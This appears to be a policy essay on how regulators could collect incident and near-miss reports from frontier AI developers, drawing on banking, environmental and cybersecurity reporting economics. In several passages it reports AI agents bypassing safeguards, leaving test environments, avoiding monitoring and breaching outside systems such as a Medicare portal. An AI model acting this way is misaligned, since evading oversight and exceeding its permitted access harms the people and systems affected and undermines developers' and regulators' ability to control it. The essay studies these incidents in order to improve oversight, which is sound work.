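In the load example, developers sent too much because nobody had asked them to filter. Penalties can also cause over-reporting. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models banks that must report suspicious transfers to the government, which uses the reports to decide what to investigate. The government fines a bank if it prosecutes money laundering that the bank did not report, but never fines a bank for reporting an honest transfer.

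Suppose 100 of every 1,000 transfers are criminal. The bank's monitoring flags 80 of them, but also 180 of the 900 legitimate ones. If the bank reports only the 260 flagged transfers, about 31% of the reported transfers are criminal, compared with less than 3% of the rest, so the government can concentrate on the reports. With one plausible set of costs, the best policy in the model is to determine whether each of 240 reported transfers and 60 others is criminal. This catches about 75 of the 100 criminal transfers.

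If the bank reports all 1,000 transfers, the government learns nothing from the reports. The same 300 investigations, spread evenly, catch only 30 criminal transfers, as many as if the bank had reported nothing.

Whether the bank reports every transfer depends on the size of the fine. A transfer without a warning sign has a 2.7% chance of being criminal, and the government has about an 8% chance of discovering a criminal transfer that the bank didn't report. The bank's risk of a fine for not reporting a transfer without a warning sign is therefore about 0.22%. If a report costs $100 to write, the bank saves money by reporting even these transfers once the fine exceeds about $45,600. If monitoring also costs $100 per transfer, the bank has no reason to monitor at all when the fine is below about $19,400. The fine works as intended only between those two amounts.

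As fines rise, successful prosecutions first increase and then fall back to where they started. Takáts concludes, surprisingly, that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes. The government already investigates unreported transfers more thoroughly when the harm is greater, so a bank that doesn't report is more likely to be caught.

American data from the time fit the model. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, raised its fines for missing reports from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the activity was suspicious.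 But the data cover only a few years, and much else changed in that time, including the government's priorities after the attacks of September 2001. Takáts himself calls the evidence scattered.

A later Italian study, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), compared banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with the model, in which more pressure improves reporting up to a point, but it means that a rise in reports does not by itself show that they have become less useful.

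Laws on frontier AI resemble Takáts's banking rules in that developers can be fined for not reporting, while a truthful but needless report takes little more than the effort of writing it. But his model also depends on two conditions that don't fit AI incidents well. Banks in the model can only report or stay silent, but a developer can also say how serious it thinks an event was. Banks also report their customers' crimes, while developers report their own failures. Takáts can recommend lower fines because he regards banks as honest informants. Developers have reasons to stay silent, so lower fines could leave a regulator with too few reports.

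Takáts also suggests charging a fee for each report, because every report makes the others less noticeable and the bank that files it does not bear the harm. A fee would be awkward for a regulator trying to encourage developers to report. Asking developers to rank their events would have a similar effect. If the regulator asked each of ten developers for its ten most serious events of the month, it would receive 100 reports, as many as its staff can examine, and no developer could protect itself by sending everything. A developer with 30 serious events would leave out 20, so it should also state how many events it chose from and how many of them it considered serious.

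### Banks' reports and the government's requests

The United States now collects far more bank reports than when Takáts wrote. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022. They also filed 21.5 million of the reports required for any cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it looks suspicious. Even a precise trigger can produce a very large number of reports.

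Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, law enforcement agencies can also ask banks, through FinCEN, to search their records for accounts and transactions of people or companies that the agencies reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism. In fiscal 2025 agencies made 1,065 such requests, which named 6,883 subjects and produced 64,259 positive responses. Banks filed about 4,500 suspicious activity reports for every request. Requests have become more common, though. ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026) reports a total of 8,469 since late 2002, so fiscal 2025 accounts for about an eighth of them.

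The two numbers measure different things. A positive response shows only that a bank has a match, and investigators must then get the details. A suspicious activity report describes conduct that the authorities may not have known about. The requests are efficient because investigators already have a name to search for. No regulator had such a lead on the Medicare breach in August 2026.

Nobody could read 13,000 reports a day carefully, but investigators search them, mostly to look up people they already suspect. Agencies ran 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal 2025. The tax authority's criminal investigators searched it in 94% of their cases, and in almost 89% of the cases they opened, the main subject appeared in at least one filing. Only 11.7% of their investigations began with a filing.

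A regulator of AI could use incident reports in the same way. Developers would file short notices in a standard form, and officials would search them when something went wrong. If a library of these notices had existed in July, officials could have responded to Hugging Face's announcement of the intrusion by searching it for tests in which agents had reached the internet. They would have found the events of May only if OpenAI had reported them. Storing reports also doesn't warn anyone unless someone reads them, which is a more serious drawback for AI incidents than for tax crime because an agent can do its damage within days. FinCEN's figures count searches and cases, so they don't show how many of the 4.8 million reports anyone opened.

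Regulators of frontier AI have a clear advantage over FinCEN because only about ten developers make the most advanced models, while FinCEN receives reports from some 335,000 institutions and other filers. Even among FinCEN's filers, the ten largest sent about 45% of all suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. With so few developers, an AI regulator could agree with each of them on how to filter events and then inspect how the filter works.

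### Should near misses be reportable by law?

If the duty to report were widened, many of the additional reports would be about near misses. In its September brief, GovAI recommends making near misses reportable by law and requiring independent investigations of the most serious ones. The Frontier Model Forum considers voluntary channels better suited to them. It warns that important signals could be buried among the reports, and that companies will interpret vague definitions differently, so officials cannot compare their reports. It also argues that governments should build the capacity to act on reports while they introduce the duty to file them.

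In late September, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents from recent months in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The models had bypassed safeguards, created message boards, left their test environments or tried to avoid monitoring. Only some of the attempts succeeded, and most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm. The sources expected the total to grow.

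If there were 20,000 such events over five months, a duty to report every one would produce 4,000 reports a month. If the 40 people who worked on safety at the EU's AI Office before August did nothing else, and each examined ten events a month, they would get through 400, a tenth of the reports. These figures are illustrative, since Axios gave neither an exact count nor an exact period, but a regulator could hire several times as many people and still be overloaded.

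However, many of the incidents would not be near misses under a sensible definition. Axios's sources compared some of the tests to red-teaming, in which a developer deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. In one set of experiments, for instance, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but Anthropic had set tasks that the model could not solve without leaving. When a test is meant to provoke such an attempt and the test environment contains it, a regulator learns little from the attempt about how close anyone came to harm. A rule could exclude these attempts, but it should not exclude everything that happens during a test, because the Hugging Face breach began in one.

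The dispute also conflates whether developers must report near misses with how many reports the regulator receives. A voluntary channel that worked perfectly would overload officials just as much as a broad duty. The Forum's argument depends on the claim that a legal duty makes companies report more than is useful, and Takáts's model supports this only where the penalty for silence is high. In the same model, a bank that faces no penalty does not monitor, which is a reason to doubt purely voluntary reporting. Developers have other reasons to monitor their agents, but the model supports a modest penalty better than a severe one or none.

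The Forum's own channel does not replace reports to a regulator, because the sharing has been among member companies. They signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. The two federal centres that have invited voluntary reports of near misses since October are closer to what it recommends.

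CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2024 combining mandatory reporting of certain incidents with a voluntary channel. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examined nine industries and found that reporting systems rarely combine learning from incidents with holding companies to account, because the two goals often require opposite designs. A government that wants both may need separate systems. A 2026 opinion piece in Independent Australia proposed that Australia's AI Safety Institute keep a register of near misses and that existing regulators set the reporting thresholds in their own fields.

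Developers also have limited capacity to review incidents. OpenAI said in September that its review of its models' behavior during training and evaluation would take months because of its scale and the need to assess each case, as quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, conceded that the review had not gone as fast as the company would have liked. If developers had to describe every near miss within days, they would send many reports before they knew what had happened. A near miss is worth reporting individually when little stood between the agent and an outside system. OpenAI's failed attempt of 8 May might qualify, since other agents got through 18 days later.

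### Totals and automated sorting

Regulators could receive the remaining near misses as totals, which would extend the periodic summaries that Arnold and Llerena favour. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent tests a month. In March its agents try to get round an internet block in 30 of them, and in April, with a new model, in 90. Chance alone would typically move a count of 30 by only five or six, so one line in a monthly table would show that something had changed. Without the totals, officials would have to read and count 120 separate reports to learn this.

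April's total of 90 attempts also wouldn't show whether any had succeeded, unless the developer had to list successes separately. Two developers' totals are not comparable if one runs more tests like Anthropic's, in which leaving the test environment is the only way to solve the task. A useful table would therefore include the number of runs and list tests designed to provoke misbehaviour on a separate line.

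Software could also sort individual reports before officials read them. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to classify reports from a public database of AI incidents. The tracker's staff ran a pilot study comparing eight models with two expert reviewers to test whether the models classify incidents as consistently as people do. Consistency would help a regulator but wouldn't be enough, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

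Even an accurate sorting tool can fail when serious events are rare. Suppose a tool flags 95% of serious events and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and the regulator's staff can examine 100 flagged events. If 10 of 1,000 events are serious, the tool flags about 59, including 9 or 10 of the serious ones, and staff can examine them all. If only 10 of 10,000 events are serious, it flags about 509, and staff who chose 100 of these at random would find about two serious events. A tool that ranked events by severity would do better, as long as its highest rankings were accurate.

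Developers already use models to search their own records. If a regulator sorted reports with a similar model, the two might miss the same events, and their agreement would give officials false confidence. So the regulator should have people, not another model, examine its sample of rejected events.

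## What reporting and reading cost

Reports take time to prepare and read. The developer has to detect an event, reconstruct what happened, write an account, have lawyers review it, and answer any follow-up questions. The regulator has to read and check the account. Some of this work depends on whether the developer or the regulator starts the exchange.

| Cost | Proactive report | Answer to a request | Does a second regulator add to it? |
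|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to share | Developer compares each event with the trigger | Regulator writes the question | Yes, if its trigger or question differs |
| Detecting and reconstructing the event | Developer | Developer | Very little |
| Writing | Developer, guessing what the reader needs | Developer, following the question | Yes, if its format differs |
| Legal review | Developer | Developer | Usually |
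| Follow-up questions | Both | Both | Yes |
| Reading and checking | Regulator, for every report that arrives | Regulator, for the answers it asked for | Yes, unless regulators share the work |

Reconstructing a complicated incident is probably the most work, but the developer does most of it only once. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies already produce much of the information that transparency rules would make them disclose, so sharing it costs them considerably less. This applies to an incident that a developer has investigated for its own purposes, but less so to one like the Medicare breach if the developer has to search months of old logs to find it.

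### Official estimates

The best official figures come from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 US law. It will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report significant cyberattacks to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The estimates below are therefore for the version CISA proposed in April 2024.

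CISA expected its proposed rule on reporting cyber incidents to cost companies and the government more than $2.6 billion in total by 2033, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024). CRN's *CISA* gives the expected number of reports as 210,525, which works out at about $12,350 each. Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* (2024) puts the companies' share at about $1.4 billion. That leaves about $1.2 billion for the government, or $5,700 a report, so receiving reports would cost almost as much as sending them. The government's share presumably has to cover computer systems as well as readers. Bommasani and colleagues put CISA's own costs "in the billions", apparently because they include the companies' share.

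The average is a poor estimate of what one more report would cost. According to CISA's analysis, as quoted by Inside Cybersecurity (2024), initial costs are the main cost driver. All 316,244 organisations covered by the rule would have had to learn it, including the many that would never file a report. Bommasani and colleagues write that companies bear a reporting cost only when an adverse event occurs, but CISA's analysis suggests that preparing for one can cost more than reporting it.

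Filling in a form can be cheap. CISA has a separate form for voluntary reports and reports made under other laws. The agency estimates that an initial report takes three hours, according to PRIA (2025), a service that summarises federal rules. At $100 an hour, that would cost $300.

No government seems to have published a similar estimate for frontier AI. The cost of learning a rule would matter much less, because only about ten developers would have to learn it. Three hours may be about right for California's short report, but not for the EU's final report, which has to explain the root cause. Searching for incidents can cost far more than either report. One day of OpenAI's log search costs more than $500,000, as much as 40 average reports under CISA's estimate, although OpenAI had reasons to search its logs even without a duty to report.

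### Why both sides have to make an effort

A report that nobody understands wastes both sides' time. Dewatripont and Tirole (2005), in *Modes of Communication*, treat communication as joint work in which each side must put in effort. They drop the assumption, made in Grossman's and Milgrom's models of disclosure, that a regulator understands evidence as soon as a developer shows it. Their example is a thirty-page proof of a new theorem. A reader who has only a minute or knows little mathematics has to rely on the author's reputation, so the proof is worth no more to that reader than an unsupported claim.

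Let x be the developer's effort and y the regulator's, both between 0 and 1. The chance that the regulator understands the report is:

p = xy

If the developer's effort is 0.9 and the regulator's is 0.2, the chance is 0.18. If both are 0.5, the chance is 0.25, even though total effort has fallen from 1.1 to 1.0. In the first case, raising the developer's effort from 0.9 to 1 would add only 0.02 to the chance, while raising the regulator's from 0.2 to 0.3 would add 0.09.

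A long report to an unprepared office can achieve less than a short one to an office that asked for it, because officials who ask a question have usually decided why they want the answer and who will read it. The Australian government had made no such preparations for OpenAI's email about Medicare, which sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours. But officials can also be slow to read answers they asked for. The EU's AI Office was still analysing the replies to its August requests eleven weeks later.

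Each side's effort also depends on the other's. In a simplified version of the model, understanding is worth a to the developer and b to the regulator, and an effort of e costs e³/3, so that each further bit of effort costs more than the last. The developer chooses x to maximise axy − x³/3, and the regulator chooses y to maximise bxy − y³/3. This gives:

x² = ay and y² = bx

Multiplying the two equations gives xy = ab, so the chance of understanding is ab. If a and b are both 0.5, each side makes an effort of 0.5 and the chance is 0.25. Suppose understanding is worth half as much to the regulator, perhaps because it has no power to act on the report. Its effort falls to about 0.31. The developer's effort also falls, to about 0.40, because careful writing achieves less when the regulator reads less carefully, and the chance of understanding drops to 0.125.

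The regulator may also face a fixed cost to start reading, such as finding an official who knows how AI agents work. Before this cost, its net gain from reading is about 0.08 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. If the fixed cost is 0.03, the regulator reads the report only in the first case. In the second, a developer that expects the report to go unread makes no effort either. Dewatripont and Tirole call this a breakdown of communication.

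### When the developer would rather not be clear

The discussion so far assumes that the developer wants the regulator to understand, but a developer that has to report its own failure may not. Dewatripont and Tirole describe managers who give their board huge amounts of minor information to keep it away from sensitive issues, and patent lawyers who cite piles of mildly relevant patents so that a hurried examiner misses the closest ones. Both do this because supplying too little information would look suspicious.

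One of their examples can be adapted to incident reports. Suppose an official has time to read only one document per incident. Developers handle 80% of incidents well and 20% badly, and half of all incidents are complicated and take two documents to explain. When a developer has handled a simple incident well, it sends one document, and the official reads it and closes the case. When a developer has handled an incident badly, it always sends two to make the case look complicated.

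Two-document files then make up 60% of the total, and a third of them hide bad handling. If the benefit of closing a good case equals the harm of closing a bad one, the official does best to close all these files without understanding them. With time to read both documents, the official would catch every bad case. A page limit would not help, because some well-handled incidents need the second document.

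### Deadlines during an emergency

Reporting an incident in the first hours after its discovery is difficult because the engineers who understand it best also have to contain it. The law firm ZwillGen expected CIRCIA's short deadlines to strain teams doing both at once. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines set on the assumption that a company has already analysed the root cause will either produce premature, unreliable reports or place an unrealistic burden on it.

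CIRCIA's proposed rule would require companies to submit detailed incident reports within 72 hours. According to CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, each report would cover the affected systems, the dates, the weaknesses the attacker exploited, the attacker's techniques, the company's defences and how well its response was working. Companies would only have to supply the information they had, but they would have to add substantial new information "promptly" until the incident was over. CISA takes "promptly" to mean within 24 hours, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Proposes Sweeping Cyber Incident Reporting for U.S. Companies*.

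The EU's Code of Practice requires an update only every four weeks. If a 24-hour rule had covered the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would have had to send a separate update for each substantial finding in the five weeks before its technical report.

A short first notice takes engineers away from containment for minutes rather than days. It can be limited to a contact for officials and what staff have seen, such as what the agent reached and whether it is still active. The company can explain the cause later, since it may have to withdraw an early explanation, as Anthropic partly did after July.

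Dewatripont and Tirole's analysis of communication in stages also supports making the first notice clear. If the receiver understands the first message, it infers that the sender is motivated, and both sides put more effort into the next one. If the first message is confusing, the receiver may stop listening. In a two-way exchange, officials can also ask questions, so the developer can concentrate on what they have not understood. But both sides may take less care the first time if they expect a second chance.

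For less urgent events, periodic reports can save more time. If legal review takes ten hours per filing plus two hours for each incident in it, twelve incidents a year would take 144 hours to review in separate filings and 64 hours in quarterly ones. The regulator would learn of each incident about six weeks later on average. Arnold and Llerena also cite an argument from evaluators such as METR that periodic reports remove a reason to rush risk assessments before a model's release.

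### Several regulators, several forms

An American company may have to report the same cyberattack several times. In its *Comments on 89 Fed. Reg. 23644*, Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, cites a count of 52 federal reporting requirements in effect or proposed, involving 22 agencies. A listed defence contractor could have 72 hours to tell CISA, 72 hours to tell the Department of War and four days to tell investors, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*.

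Frontier developers have fewer forms to fill in, but those for Brussels, California and New York differ just as much. One remedy is mutual recognition, in which a regulator accepts a report the company has already made to another regulator. Under CIRCIA's proposed rule, a report to another federal agency would count as a report to CISA if the two agencies had an agreement and a way to share reports, and the report contained substantially similar information and could reach CISA in time. In *Regulatory Comment CISA Cyber Incident Reporting*, NAFCU, an association of credit unions, doubted that its members could use this exception, because their own regulator wants an early alert without a lengthy assessment, while CISA wants forensic detail.

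AI laws have the same problem. New York's brief summary could not replace the EU's report. The EU's first report would contain most of what New York requires, but for a serious cybersecurity breach it could arrive on the fifth day, two days after New York's deadline.

It is unclear how far the final CIRCIA rule will reduce duplication. Jenner & Block found that the 2024 proposal expanded reporting without harmonising it with existing federal duties. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has since said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

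A common form requires less agreement, because regulators can share some questions and keep others separate. CISA's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* describes an online form on which a company identifies the rules it is reporting under and sees only the relevant questions. CISA then passes the report to other regulators with which it has agreements. In November 2026 CISA launched an updated form that uses standard terms for attackers' techniques, so that its staff can compare reports more easily. Regulators of frontier AI could agree on a few questions for the first notice, due by the shortest of their deadlines, and ask their other questions separately.

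Common forms tend to grow, however. Of the three comments CISA received on its draft, two asked for more questions, and CISA agreed to add them. The third asked for fewer, and CISA agreed only in part. It dropped a question about violations of law and policy, and accepted that companies should sometimes be able to group similar systems instead of describing each one. CISA also does not control how other agencies use the reports it passes on, which may worry a developer if one of those agencies can fine the company.

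### When a request costs more than a report

A narrow question from a prepared office can take both sides less work than a report, but a broad one can take the developer much more. An official can write "list every case in which an agent acted without permission" in a minute, and the developer may need months to answer. Neither side has enough reason to hold back, because officials do the reading when a developer reports too much, and the developer does the searching when an official asks for too much.

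Repeated and uncoordinated requests make this worse. Suppose a developer needs 1,000 hours to search its records and 50 hours to write up the results and get legal review. If five regulators accept the same answer, the developer spends 1,050 hours. If each wants a different format, it spends 1,250. If they also define incidents so differently that it has to repeat the search for each regulator, it spends 5,250. By comparison, 50 separate reports at 20 hours each would take 1,000 hours.

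A rule requiring proactive reports can also add the cost of answering follow-up requests. Business Roundtable notes that a report can trigger demands for more documents, interviews and audits.

Regulators can reduce this burden by checking what already exists before they ask. The Paperwork Reduction Act required CISA to explain why it needed the information in its standard form, look for similar collections and respond to public comments. Officials sending a request to a few developers could take simpler steps, such as asking what each has already searched and accepting an answer written for another authority. When the AI Office asked on 6 November about the number of incidents, Anthropic had already searched its transcripts and could probably answer with little extra work. OpenAI had said in September that its review would take months, so the same question may have required far more work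 from it.

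## Trust, penalties and legal protection

A developer may not report an incident because it fears what will happen afterwards, even if the report takes only an hour to write. Officials could use the report as grounds for a fine, pass it to another agency or let it leak to the press. Trust here means the developer's confidence that officials will use the information only as promised, and the regulator's confidence that the report is true and leaves out nothing important.

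A developer's distrust of the regulator weakens voluntary reporting first. The company must answer a binding request whether or not it trusts the officials who sent it, although its lawyers can limit the answer to what the request demands. If the regulator doesn't trust the developer, neither another report nor a reply that only repeats what was reported adds much. Officials then need a way to check the developer's account, such as original logs or access for an outside investigator, and they usually have to ask for it.

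Kolt and colleagues list four reasons a developer might hesitate to report. Reporting could reveal its trade secrets to competitors, damage its reputation, and expose it to legal liability. It might also take these risks while its rivals report nothing. A regulator can ease the last concern by asking every developer the same question.

### When silence costs more than reporting

A developer that has discovered an incident can compare the cost of reporting it with the cost of hiding it. Let R be everything that reporting would cost, including legal fees, lost business and any reduced fine. Let F be the penalty for concealment and p the chance that the regulator finds out. A developer that cares only about money reports if:

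R < pF

With a penalty of $1 million and a 10% chance of discovery, concealing an incident costs a developer $100,000 on average, so concealment saves money if reporting would cost more than that. A 50% chance of discovery raises the average cost to $500,000. The EU's maximum penalty is higher, at €600 million for a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. Even a 1% chance of paying that much costs €6 million on average, though the Commission might well impose less.

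A regulator can use this comparison to obtain reports without making violations cheaper. The standard analysis is Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose developers run 1,000 tests a year, and 100 of them lead to an incident that breaks a rule. The regulator inspects 10% of the tests, and an inspection always detects an incident if there was one. Without self-reporting, it carries out 100 inspections and finds about 10 incidents. Now suppose the fine is $1 million for an incident found by inspection but $75,000 for one the developer reports, and a report costs $20,000 to prepare. Reporting then costs $95,000, slightly less than the average cost of not reporting, which is $100,000 (10% of $1 million), so developers report all 100 incidents. The regulator now inspects only 90 tests, 10% of the remaining 900, and learns of 100 incidents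 instead of about 10.

Those 90 fruitless inspections are an obvious target for budget cuts, but if the regulator stops them, p falls to zero and developers again gain by not reporting incidents.

Kaplow and Shavell name two advantages of self-reporting. The authority saves resources because it doesn't have to detect those who report. Companies also bear less risk because they pay a known amount instead of facing a chance of a much larger one. This second advantage probably matters less to a frontier developer than to a small company that a $1 million fine could ruin. Robert Innes added in 1999 that companies which report can repair the damage at lower cost. In the example, 90 victims would otherwise depend on the developer to tell them voluntarily, and an organisation cannot fix a vulnerability it does not know about.

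### Publicity and leaks

For a well-known developer, bad publicity may cost more than any fine. Suppose an incident costs the developer $2 million in lost business if the public learns of it, a report costs $50,000 to prepare, and developers that report incidents pay no fine. A developer that hides the incident still risks both the $1 million penalty and the lost business.

| | 10% chance of discovery | 50% chance of discovery |
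|---|---|---|
| Average cost of hiding the incident | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| Cost of a report that becomes public | $2.05 million | $2.05 million |
| Cost of a report that stays confidential | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Highest chance of a leak at which reporting still pays | 12.5% | 72.5% |

The developer reports at both levels of scrutiny if reports stay confidential, and at neither if they become public, even though the regulator has waived the fine. The last row shows how much the developer must trust the regulator before it will report. With a 10% chance of discovery, it reports only if it thinks the regulator will keep the report confidential at least seven times out of eight. With a 50% chance, it reports even if it expects the regulator to leak most of what it receives. Scrutiny can therefore make up for a lack of trust, at least when the developer knows about the incident and the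 penalty for hiding it is real.

### Why questions bring in reports that nobody asked for

Suppose that the costs of reporting a developer's incidents are spread evenly between zero and $1 million. If the penalty for not reporting is $1 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, the developer reports a tenth of them. If the chance is 50%, it reports half. Anything that makes discovery more likely increases reporting, including inspections, requests for information and whistleblower protection.

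Penalties for false answers can discourage developers from hiding incidents even before officials ask about them. If a developer expects officials to ask for a list of incidents every January, and knows it would be fined for a false answer, it has less to gain from hiding an incident in November. A question about one incident already in the news is a much weaker deterrent, because it hardly raises the chance that officials will discover other incidents.

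Requests for information can also discourage voluntary reports. If a company receives the same leniency for answering a request as for volunteering a report, it may as well wait for the request, which might never come. A regulator that wants voluntary reports has to offer more leniency for them than for answers to requests.

### The evidence from environmental law

The best evidence on this comes from American environmental law. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) recounts how the brewer Coors was fined in the early 1990s for violations it had found and reported itself. Some states responded with laws that protected companies' internal audits. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its own scheme, the Audit Policy. The agency divides a fine into one part for the gravity of the violation and another that takes back what the company gained from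 it. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, discloses it promptly and corrects it pays nothing for gravity but may still have to give up the gain.

Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003, according to Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (2007). Some had only missed paperwork, such as a report on toxic emissions. Others had sent hazardous waste to unauthorised sites or had not installed required pollution controls.

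In *Turning Themselves In*, Short and Toffel used a dataset of these disclosures to study why companies report themselves. Facilities were more likely to disclose if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. Larger facilities and those the EPA had singled out for closer scrutiny also disclosed more. Apart from the one about size, these findings fit the model directly, because each involves a reason to expect discovery.

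The EPA sometimes made the threat of inspection explicit. Toffel and Short note that it wrote to small steelworks known as minimills, offering them leniency if they reported violations "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections of minimills". Short and Toffel found that regulators had to devote substantial enforcement resources to getting companies to take part.

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used it but whose violations the authorities had discovered. This choice of comparison group may partly explain the result. If inspectors had caught many of the companies in that group, it would have been inspected unusually often, which could hide an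 effect on the companies that disclosed. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that every inspection leads to disclosure.

*Coming Forward* found that companies were more likely to voluntarily correct their published earnings after wrongdoing when they faced informal pressure from others in their industry, and less likely to do so in response to formal sanctions. The study covered more than 2,500 listed American companies over eight years, 170 of which made such corrections. The finding is a problem for a regulator that relies on heavy fines, but it doesn't contradict the model. Tougher sanctions can raise the cost of a confession (R) as well as the penalty for concealment (F), and if R rises by more than pF, fewer companies come forward.

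A higher chance of discovery has no such drawback. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, an article on Short and Toffel's later work, concludes that companies keep their promises to police themselves more because regulators watch them than because regulators threaten them. The article also quotes law professor James Salzman, who points to data suggesting that big penalties improve compliance. Short says in the article that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki played that role.

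*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found that companies tended to use the EPA's leniency policy for violations of reporting rules, and less for more serious breaches of emission limits and permits. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that companies don't disclose significant violations because doing so under the policy isn't in their interest. Internal audits may also find more missing paperwork than illegal pollution, and the EPA excludes the most harmful violations from the policy. Still, an AI regulator that offered similar terms should expect many reports of trivial misbehaviour and fewer of serious break-ins.

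### Whether a company that reports deserves more trust

A voluntary report is an admission that something went wrong, but it also suggests that the company looks for problems and owns up to them. To test which interpretation was more accurate, Toffel and Short followed facilities that had disclosed violations. In the 2007 version of their paper, they found that regulators then scrutinized these facilities less, and that the facilities complied better with the Clean Air Act.

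Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008) found that, among facilities with clean records, those that had committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. It found no evidence of this among facilities with poor records. Regulators seemed to recognize the difference, since they gave an "inspection holiday" only to the facilities with clean records. The abstract of the 2011 version concludes that this relief was warranted.

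The facilities chose whether to disclose, so these results don't prove that disclosing made them cleaner. Well-run facilities may have been more willing to disclose and also more likely to improve. Even then, disclosure would be a good enough signal for a regulator deciding whom to inspect, provided the regulator looks at the company's record as well as its latest report. Frontier developers, however, have short records, and much of what anyone knows about their past incidents comes from the developers themselves.

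Inspection holidays also lower the probability of detection (p). A developer that expects no inspections for two years after reporting one incident has more reason to hide the next. The EPA never promised fewer inspections and maintained that audits do not replace them.

Toffel and Short explain the reports' value with the economics of signalling. A signal separates good companies from bad ones only if it costs the bad ones too much to imitate. Suppose a report costs a careful developer $200,000 and a careless one $400,000, because the regulator will find more problems at the careless one when it follows up. If reporting earns a developer lighter scrutiny worth $300,000, only the careful developer reports, and the regulator is right to trust it more. If a legal protection then lowers the cost to both by $150,000, the careless developer's cost falls to $250,000, so it reports too. The regulator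 hears about more incidents but can no longer use reporting to tell the two developers apart.

Legal protection therefore brings regulators more information but makes each report weaker evidence of the developer's good character. This trade-off is usually worthwhile for a regulator that wants to learn about incidents, but a regulator that uses reports to decide which developers to leave alone should be more hesitant to accept it.

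### The argument for legal protection

Lawmakers can protect a report in three main ways. A safe harbour shields the company from some legal consequences of what it reports, such as fines. A use limit lets officials read a report and act on the danger but restricts its use as evidence against the company. Confidentiality restricts who can see it. A law can provide one without the others, as California does when it keeps incident reports out of public records without offering leniency.

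The argument for such protection has four premises:

- Developers know about incidents that the regulator would not otherwise discover in time.
- Fear of the consequences keeps some developers from reporting them.
- Protection would remove enough of that fear to change their decision.
- What the regulator learns is worth more than the penalties and publicity it gives up.

The incidents of 2026 support the first premise well. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal might never have become known without the company's email. It is less clear that fear of legal consequences caused the silence. Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI's legal advisers resisted a wider investigation, and the company gave other reasons for its delay in the Medicare case.

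On the third premise, *Turning Themselves In* compares state laws that gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they disclosed with state laws that gave them audit privilege, which keeps a company's internal audit documents out of legal proceedings. The study found some evidence that immunity encouraged disclosure, but none that privilege did. This suggests that companies respond more to relief from penalties than to protection for their audit documents. Even immunity may not be enough for AI developers, because a regulator that waives its own fine cannot stop a victim from suing or a foreign authority from imposing another penalty. In the publicity example above, a waiver made no difference unless the report was also confidential.

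When a regulator gives up a fine to get an incident report, the value of the trade depends on what officials do with the information. If they use it to warn ten other developers about a flaw in a common testing tool, the report could be worth far more than the fine, but the regulator gains nothing if nobody reads it.

Use limits offer a compromise by letting officials punish a developer using evidence from elsewhere, but a report helps them find that evidence. If the limit covers only the report itself, the developer gains little protection, because officials can request the underlying logs the next day. If it also covers anything they find by following up the report, a developer could protect itself by reporting every damaging fact before an investigator found it. The authority would then have to prove that it would have discovered the evidence anyway.

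### Negligence, victims and late confessions

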